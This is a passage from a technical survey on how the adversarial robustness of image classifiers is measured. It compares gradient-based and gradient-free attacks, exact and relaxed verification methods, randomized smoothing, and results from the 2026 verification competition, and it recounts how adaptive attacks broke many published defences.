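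The decision-based attack does not strictly refute the conjecture, because it is not a first-order attack. But it does contradict a related argument by Mądry and colleagues, that the guarantee should be even stronger against attackers who can only query the network, since they have less information. Here an attacker with less information did much better. PGD training produced the threshold filters without anyone designing them, so a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way might also have learned some masking.

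### A search without gradients

Uesato and colleagues tested for this on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with the 2017 method. Their attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), estimates slopes by trying things out. It draws a random vector $v$ that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel value, measures the margin $m$ a short distance away in both directions, and computes

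$$g=\frac{m(x+cv)-m(x-cv)}{2c}\,v$$

where $c$ is the size of the trial step. The attack averages thousands of such estimates, steps in the direction that lowers the margin, and projects back into the allowed set. A true gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so small ripples in the loss can make it misleading. Trial steps of finite size can reach past the ripples.

On 1,000 test images with shifts of up to 8 brightness levels, the network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two images (0.2%). The two attacks reached similar margins on almost all images.

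This is decent evidence because SPSA can detect masking. It reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence whose gradients are useless to an attacker, from 75% to 10%. The result is weaker evidence about what PGD misses, since SPSA failed on about 4% of the images, all of which PGD had attacked successfully. Uesato and colleagues call the comparison "far from conclusive" but count it as evidence that PGD is nearly optimal for networks of this kind.

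A different gradient-free method also did worse than gradient search on CIFAR-10, but it did better on MNIST. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, on both of MadryLab's networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, it left 53.10% of images correctly classified, while their best gradient attack left 44.28%. On the MNIST network, it left 88.56%, while their two improved versions of PGD left 90.57% each. The MNIST result shows that an ordinary gradient search stops too early on that network, but not that gradients are useless there, because the PGD versions had far fewer restarts than the 1,800 that Gowal and colleagues used.

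### The record of the CIFAR-10 network

The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 belongs to the network in their paper. The network that outsiders have attacked ever since is the one from MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), which had the same kind of training but started from 47.04% under the same 20-step attack. Its accuracy has since developed as follows:

| Year | Attack | Attacked accuracy |
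|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FGSM | 55.55% |
| 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, one start | 47.04% |
| 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 starts | 45.21% |
| 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 starts | 44.51% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted combined with PGD | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that collects the lowest known accuracy for each network, includes models from 2024 and still lists this one at 44.04%. That differs from the 2019 figure by one image in 10,000. Accuracy has fallen by three percentage points in total since the first PGD run, and more than half of that drop came from starting PGD ten times instead of once.

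The network classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. The first PGD run, in 2017, took little computation and fooled the network on 4,010 of these. The best attack since then fooled it on 4,311. The first run therefore achieved 93% of the best known result, and using ten starts raises that to 97%.

### What the stability supports

The last part of the decline directly tests the conjecture and shows where plain PGD falls short. Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts eventually stopped helping on CIFAR-10, and that changing the objective helped more. Their MultiTargeted attack runs PGD separately for each wrong class and raises that class's score relative to the correct one.

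Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage of MultiTargeted with a three-class classifier whose input is a single number. At one end of the allowed interval, the second class gets close to the correct one but never overtakes it. At the other end, the third class does overtake it. PGD on the ordinary margin moves towards whichever end is uphill from its starting point. Half of all starting points lead to the harmless end, so two random starts find the mistake only 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always find it. The comparison was repeated on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where an attacker could fool the classifier, and MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them.

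They also prove that MultiTargeted finds the worst case whenever the network is exactly linear over a convex allowed set, such as an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball. Real networks aren't exactly linear, but the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks they examined are close to linear around an image, while the MNIST network is not. This gives a reason to expect gradient search to work on the CIFAR-10 network, beyond the fact that nobody has beaten it by much, and explains why the MNIST network needs so many restarts.

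A strong gradient search still doesn't guarantee that no allowed attack can succeed. No attack in this record has broken the remaining 4,403 images, but the most successful attacks all follow gradients, so they may share a weakness. The gradient-free checks make this less of a concern but don't rule it out.

The conjecture also fails for networks in general. Croce and Hein attacked a 2019 CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Wang had trained with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training. An improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 64.42%. The same algorithm with a targeted loss, which also uses only gradients, left it at 37.29%. On MadryLab's network, the corresponding figures were 44.75% and 44.28%. The conjecture therefore describes MadryLab's PGD-trained network well, but the feature-scattering network shows that a network can have high accuracy under PGD while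 another first-order attack fools it on many more inputs.

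## The view that only a proof counts

Attackers have failed to fool MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network on 4,403 test images. On a stricter view, it is still undecided whether an allowed attack could fool the network on those images. The attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the 2017 guarantee needs an upper bound that holds across the whole allowed set. Testing more points cannot provide an upper bound unless the attacker also knows how the network behaves between them, and establishing that takes a proof.

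Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, state the strongest form of this view. They describe the field as an arms race in which each defence works until a new attack breaks it. Since a single mistake can have serious consequences, they think attackers have been winning so far. In their opinion, only classifiers with a guarantee against every allowed change would end the race, and anything less is "security through obscurity". They class training against PGD as heuristic because it searches for the maximum loss without bounding it.

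Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the difference in terms of two estimates. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. Writing $\bar\rho$ for a proven upper bound,

$$\hat\rho\;\le\;\rho\;\le\;\bar\rho$$

If $\bar\rho$ is small, $\rho$ must also be small, whatever method the attacker uses. But it is hard to compute a $\bar\rho$ close enough to $\rho$ to be useful.

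### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a two-class network whose input is a single number $x$. The original input is 0, the attacker may shift it by up to 1, and the margin is

$$m(x)=1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad x\in[-1,1]$$

The two ReLU terms add up to $|x|$, so the margin is $1.5-|x|$. Its smallest value is 0.5, at either end of the interval, so no allowed change alters the label. Real networks cannot be simplified this way, so a verifier has to find a positive lower bound on the margin with a method that works for thousands of neurons.

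### Exact answers from integer programming and logic

A ReLU neuron has two modes. It is either off, with an output of zero, or on, and then it passes its input through unchanged. Tjeng and colleagues represent the mode by a switch $a$ that is 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

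Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=z$. Everything else in the network is linear, so finding the smallest margin is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

In the example, $l=-1$ and $u=1$ for both neurons, and the two switches have four settings. With the first neuron on and the second off, $x$ must lie between 0 and 1, and the smallest margin is 0.5. The opposite setting covers the other half of the interval and also gives 0.5. If both are on or both are off, only $x=0$ satisfies the constraints, and the margin there is 1.5. The minimum over the four settings, 0.5, is the exact answer.

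Satisfiability solvers treat the same problem as a yes-or-no question about whether any allowed $x$ has a margin of zero or less. In the example, the two neuron outputs would have to add up to at least 1.5 for such an $x$. The solver assumes a mode for one neuron and looks for a contradiction. If the first neuron is on, then $x\ge 0$, the second output is zero, and the first is at most 1, so the sum is too small. If the first neuron is off, the same argument applies to the second. Both assumptions fail, so no adversarial example exists.

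A verifier is sound if it never approves a vulnerable input, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Both of these methods are complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Tjeng and colleagues used theirs to compute, for the first time, the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier against pixel shifts of up to 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the others safe, so no stronger attack within the same limit can fool that network on more of those images.

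### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Each ReLU is either on or off, so 300 of them have about $10^{90}$ possible combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for any NP-complete problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and finding one for any of these problems would give one for all of them.

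The standard way to prove such a result is to show that a network can encode a problem already known to be hard. One candidate is 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C" can all be true at once. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each of the variables. For the condition above, the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_A-(1-x_B)-x_C\big)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To penalise values in between, add $x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ for every variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive elsewhere. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only at an assignment that makes every condition true.

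The allowed set here is an ordinary ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. If ties count as mistakes, an adversarial example exists exactly when the list of conditions has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether each network of this kind has an adversarial example could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

This applies to the worst networks, and others can be much easier to verify. Even networks built to encode logic problems are manageable at moderate sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. One task consisted of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers settled all 100 correctly.

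The number of neurons that can change mode within the allowed set matters most in practice. If $u\le 0$, the neuron is always off, and if $l\ge 0$, it is always on. Such neurons are called stable and need no switch. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The network with certified training had an average of 121 ReLUs that might change mode, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 546 ReLUs and 136 seconds for the network trained against PGD.

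Stability also explains how the solver could handle a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. It ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images for shifts of up to 8 brightness levels. But the network misclassified 73% of the images before any attack.

The solver also needs good values of $l$ and $u$. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair with a symmetric range wide enough to contain it, the average time per image on the easier of the two networks rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

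### Bounds instead of exact values

The fastest way to get such values is to propagate intervals through the network. Given the range of every input, simple arithmetic gives a range for each neuron in the first layer, then in the second, and so on up to the margin. In the example, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$. That bound is true, but it doesn't rule out a mistake, because a negative margin would mean one. The bound is loose because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1. In a deep network, errors of this kind build up from layer to layer.

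Linear bounds keep track of where the values come from. If a neuron's input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$. The right-hand sides add up to 1 because the $x$ terms cancel, so the margin is at least 0.5. This proves that the input is safe, and here the 0.5 bound is also exact.

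The integer program gives the same upper lines if each switch can take any value from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1. In the example, the constraints on the first neuron include $y\le a$ and $y\le x+1-a$, and adding these gives $y\le(x+1)/2$. The method is called a relaxation because the verifier allows more combinations of values than the network can produce.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, set out how this works for many layers. The verifier starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Where a neuron would lower the margin, the verifier substitutes its upper line, and where it would raise the margin, a lower line. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and repeating the step leads back to the input. At the end there are numbers $w$ and $b$ such that,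 for every shift $\delta$ of at most ε per pixel,

$$m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;w\cdot x+b-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

The last term is the most that such a shift can change a linear function, and FGSM attains this same quantity on a linear classifier. The computation requires no general-purpose solver and runs well on graphics processors.

For the lower line, the verifier may choose any slope between 0 and 1. Current programs tune these slopes by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Like PGD, this search may stop at a poor choice. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so a poor one makes the network look less robust than it is, whereas a poor PGD attack makes it look more robust.

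### Splitting the undecided cases

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem. In the example, it can split the interval at $x=0$. On the right half, the second neuron is always off and the first outputs at most 1, so plain interval bounds, which proved nothing on the whole interval, give a margin of at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same margin holds on the left half.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each part, discards the parts it has proved safe, and splits the rest again, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing one neuron as on or off. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear on that part and a linear program gives the exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, though the number of parts can double with each neuron it splits.

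The 2026 contest gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, ran PGD, then linear bounds without splitting, and proved 544 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and proved 1,982. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because SuperSimple did not attempt every task, and the designers of some tasks had removed the cases that plain linear bounds could prove.

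### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Better linear bounds on individual neurons may not make splitting unnecessary. For a single ReLU considered alone, the tightest convex region around its graph is a triangle, bounded above by a line and below by the two pieces of the ReLU itself. But neurons in a network depend on the same inputs, and using a separate triangle for each one discards part of that dependence.

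A small change to the example shows the loss. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the margin is 0.4 minus the first output plus the second. The outputs always cancel, so the true margin is 0.4 everywhere. But at $x=0$, the triangles allow the first neuron to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0. The best bound from the triangles is therefore −0.1, so the proof fails even though the input is safe.

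Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters on practical networks. They showed that many published verifiers are versions of the single-neuron relaxation, and that methods based on a dual problem (an alternative formulation whose solutions bound the answer to the original) have the same limit. They then computed the tightest relaxation of this type exactly, using more than 22 years of processor time across 1,000 machines.

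"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" took ten MNIST images and compared the largest ε at which the relaxation could prove safety with the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. On networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the first was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the second. Solving the relaxation exactly closed little of the gap left by faster, looser methods.

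The true radius lies between the two figures, so the gap alone does not show how much of it comes from the relaxation and how much from PGD. Tjeng and colleagues resolved this for some small MNIST networks by computing the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Under the ℓ∞ rule, the best bound from any relaxation they compared was less than half that distance. A network that was robust to shifts of 0.1 would have received a certificate for only about 0.05.

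How the network was trained makes a large difference. Salman and colleagues give results for two MNIST networks with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and ε = 0.1:

| Training | Images that can be fooled, from an exact solver | Not certified by the tightest relaxation | Not certified by a faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against PGD | between 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
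| Certified | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Even with an hour per image, the exact solver left many images undecided on the PGD-trained network. On that network, the relaxation failed to certify at least 27% of the test images even though they were safe. A failed proof, like a failed attack, is therefore weak evidence about whether an image is vulnerable.

A verifier can get around the barrier by relaxing several neurons together, using richer constraints that capture how the neurons in a layer depend on one another, or splitting the problem into cases. All of these take more time. The other option is to change the network.

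### Training a network to be provable

Certified training puts the proof into the training loop. Let $\underline m_j$ be a proven lower bound, over the whole allowed set, on the score of the correct class minus the score of class $j$. Cross-entropy grows as these differences shrink, so

$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp(-\underline m_j)\Big)$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the training images gives an upper bound on the true worst-case training loss, and gradient steps on $\theta$ can reduce this bound.

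In the worked example there is only one other class. The linear bound of 0.5 on the margin gives a loss of at most 0.474, which is below ln 2, so the input is safe. The interval bound of −0.5 gives a loss of at most 0.974, which is above ln 2 and so doesn't prove safety. PGD started from a random point would move to one end of the interval and find a loss of 0.474. This lower bound equals the linear upper bound, so the true worst-case loss is 0.474.

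Kolter and Wong obtained their bounds from the dual of the linear relaxation. Each candidate solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, and finding a good one takes about as much computation as a few passes through a slightly modified network. They trained a small MNIST classifier whose test error was provably below 8.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.1. The network for which Tjeng and colleagues found an exact error of 4.38% was trained in the same way, and the relaxation alone had already shown that its error was at most 5.82%.

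A training loss, even a proven one, covers only the training images. Kolter and Wong suggest running the verifier on each new input as it arrives. If the verifier proves that no change of up to ε to the received image alters its label, the network must give the same label to the original image, which lies within ε of the received one. An attacker therefore cannot have changed a correct label to a wrong one. The check flags every adversarial example made from a correctly classified image, but it also flags harmless images for which the proof fails.

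Loose bounds can still be good for training. Salman and colleagues point out that plain intervals, which usually prove very little about an existing network, had led to some of the best certified accuracies of the time. Training can adjust the network until the loose bound becomes tight enough, for instance by making more neurons stable. The resulting network is more constrained and usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

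### Certifying a noisy vote

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and build a second classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose for the noisy image. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

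$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$.

The formula holds because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that no classifier can treat them very differently. The most damaging base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift $\delta$, and even then the probability of the winning class is still

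$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $\Phi^{-1}$. This stays above one half as long as the size of the shift is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is what the radius formula gives when $p_B$ has its largest possible value, $1-p_A$. With σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100,000 noisy copies of the image and use a lower confidence limit for $p_A$ that is valid with 99.9% probability. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten wrong ones. A supporter of strict proofs might object to that, but the person running the test chooses this error rate in advance, whereas a failed attack comes with no error rate.

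Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the confidence limit is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so the base network usually trains on noisy images too.

The method's main advantage is scale. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with a ResNet-50. But that radius is tiny for the ℓ∞ rule. Shifting all 150,528 values of such an image by ε changes the image by 388ε in ℓ2 distance, so the certificate covers uniform shifts of only about a third of one brightness level.

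The guarantee also applies only to $g$, not to the base network $f$. The base network may have adversarial examples very close to the original image, and the certificate offers no protection if $f$ is deployed without the noise and the vote. Running $g$ means classifying many noisy copies of every input, and because the number of copies is finite, the vote can be wrong or too close to decide.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

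Deterministic verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. One standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 contest, three verifiers settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

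The field has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list seven verifiers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues list thirteen for the 2026 contest. In the main 2026 track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

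The results of α,β-CROWN vary widely by task:

| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
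| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations harder to bound than a ReLU, and the verifier could not settle more than a third of their cases even at ε = 1/255. Another entrant, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 cases. But the designers had removed the images on which PGD succeeded, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed.

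VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. But 18 cases are too few to estimate what share of ImageNet photographs the network classifies safely. The rows for the vision transformers, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet cannot be used to estimate such a share either, because the designers had filtered out images that were easy to prove safe.

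For actual certified accuracies, Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks, each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The training method mixes the loss from an attack with an interval bound, so the training loss itself is no longer a proven upper bound, and the proofs come from α,β-CROWN afterwards. The best certified accuracy for each allowed set was as follows:

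| Dataset and ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

At ε = 8/255, a user who accepts only proofs gets a network that has a guarantee for about a third of CIFAR-10 test images and misclassifies more than 40% even without an attack. MadryLab's network correctly classifies 87% of unaltered images and 44% under the best known attack, but there is no proof for that 44%. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer MadryLab's network.

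Time limits also complicate comparisons between certified networks. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a wider network was more accurate than a narrower one on unaltered images (85.37%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of test images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. With enough time, verification could show that the wider network is more robust.

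## The view that a failed attack counts only if it was built to succeed

For most large networks with ordinary or adversarial training, failed attacks are the only available evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues suggest judging this evidence by asking whether the evaluation would have found adversarial examples if the network had them.

### How much a failed search is worth

A network's obscurity to an attack is the gap between its true worst-case loss and the worst-case loss measured with that attack. Nobody can compute this gap, but if a second attack finds higher losses, the gap is at least the difference between the two attacks' results. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, so this lower bound is the drop in accuracy from the first attack to the second.

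A short calculation shows what depends on the answer to their question. Let $q$ be the probability, before the attack, that an image is foolable, and let $s$ be the probability that the attack finds an adversarial example when there is one. If the attack fails, the image is still foolable with probability

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)}$$

With $q$ = 0.5, a search that finds 95% of what exists lowers this probability to 5%, while one that finds 25% lowers it only to 43% and so provides little evidence.

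The value of $s$ depends on both the attack and the network. PGD came close to the best known result on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network, but it may miss nearly all adversarial examples on a network built differently. A new defence therefore needs its own evidence that the search was good enough.

### Presumed broken

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence works only if no attack can get past it. They advise researchers who have just built a defence to try as hard as they can to show that it is ineffective, and to imagine an "infinitely thorough" opponent who will spend whatever time the best attack requires. Mądry, whose 2017 conjecture put more trust in PGD, is a co-author.

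In the formula, this view means starting with $q$ close to 1. If $q$ = 0.9 and a search has a 95% chance of finding an adversarial example when one exists, a failed search still leaves a 31% chance that the image is foolable. Starting with a high $q$ is reasonable because, by 2025, later attacks had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

On this view, a failed attack counts only if it was adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and respecting only the agreed rules. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one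 that takes one second.

An experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows the difference this makes. They used a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, as a detector that rejects improbable images. With a threshold that rejected 1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD had made without taking the detector into account. They then added the image's improbability to the quantity that PGD minimises. The model assigned the new adversarial examples higher probabilities than the original photographs, and the detector caught none of them.

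### How a gradient search goes wrong

A gradient search works only if the gradient points towards higher loss over a useful distance. Many defences cause gradient masking, which destroys this property.

One way is to insert a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off switches, so that with ten levels the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Moving the pixel to 0.68 changes nothing, so the slope is zero there. Moving it past 0.7 flips a switch, and at that point the slope does not exist. To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues run the network forwards unchanged but compute the gradient as if the step were a smooth ramp. If the step is a filter $g$ that returns nearly the same image, they can simply leave it out of the gradient calculation:

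$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but averaged over many steps it is good enough. An attack using this gradient reduced a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0% at shifts of about 8 brightness levels, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

Randomness causes a different problem. One ImageNet defence resizes each image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many choices $t$:

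$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The designers had attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed attacking a broader set as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack lowered accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues used the averaged gradient to lower it to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

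Long computations can make the gradient vanish. PixelDefend uses a generative model to adjust an image, pixel by pixel, towards something more probable before the classifier receives it, and a gradient computed back through this long loop shrinks to almost nothing. The SPSA attack succeeded because it needs no gradient. Athalye and colleagues left the adjustment out of the gradient calculation and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Uesato and colleagues started from 75% accuracy because they tested their own version of the defence with transferred FGSM images.

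The gradient can also vanish without any special component. Writing $p_j$ for the probability of class $j$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x h_y+\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_x h_j$$

When the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ rounds to 1 and every other $p_j$ rounds to 0, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any decision. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found this problem in undefended networks. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network seemed to keep 28.7% accuracy under FGSM and 6.3% under PGD. After they corrected for near-zero losses and for the kinks in the network's building blocks, these fell to 6.9% and 0.07%.

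### Searching the wrong network

An attack can also fail because it targets a different network. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples for one network and tries them on another. Designers of filters often tested their defences this way, by attacking the classifier without the filter and then feeding the results to the full defence. Running this attack for more steps does not ensure that it finds the worst image for the full defence, because even the worst image for the classifier alone may be harmless after filtering.

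The clearest case is the guided denoiser, a network trained to clean up images before classification. It won a 2017 competition in which the attackers did not know which defence they faced. Images made to fool other networks barely lowered its accuracy. But the denoiser is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, which lowered accuracy from 75% to 0%.

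Their results for all five defences, with ε in brightness levels, were as follows:

| Defence | Dataset and ε | Accuracy under the earlier type of attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Obscurity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | below 10% | 65 points |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | below 1% | 35 points |
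| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 47% | 0 points |

Based on the design of each defence, Uesato and colleagues had expected high obscurity in the first four rows but not in the last, where the gradient-free check found almost nothing new. Five defences are a small sample, but the predictions suggest that researchers can often tell in advance whether an evaluation is likely to miss successful attacks.

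Uesato and colleagues recommend building networks that are "transparent", meaning that some efficient attack finds nearly all of their adversarial examples. One reason is that adversarial training fails when it uses a weak attack, as it did with FGSM. For example, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

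### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed, but did not prove, robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defenses relied on damaged gradients, and the team completely broke six of those under the rules each paper had set. The seventh, Defense-GAN, replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. The team's attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

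The same tests that broke most of the defences did not refute the claims of the other two papers, which both used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues, and the other used a closely related method and made much weaker claims.

### When the designers had already tried adaptive attacks

After 2018, most designers began to include adaptive attacks in their papers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from recent conferences to represent different ideas, and got past all of them. Most of the original papers had included an adaptive attack of some kind. Some of their results on CIFAR-10 were:

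| Defence | Allowed shift per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Accuracy in the designers' evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | below 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

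The thirteen defences show that labelling an attack "adaptive" guarantees little. They can't be used to estimate how often published evaluations are wrong, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them for variety.

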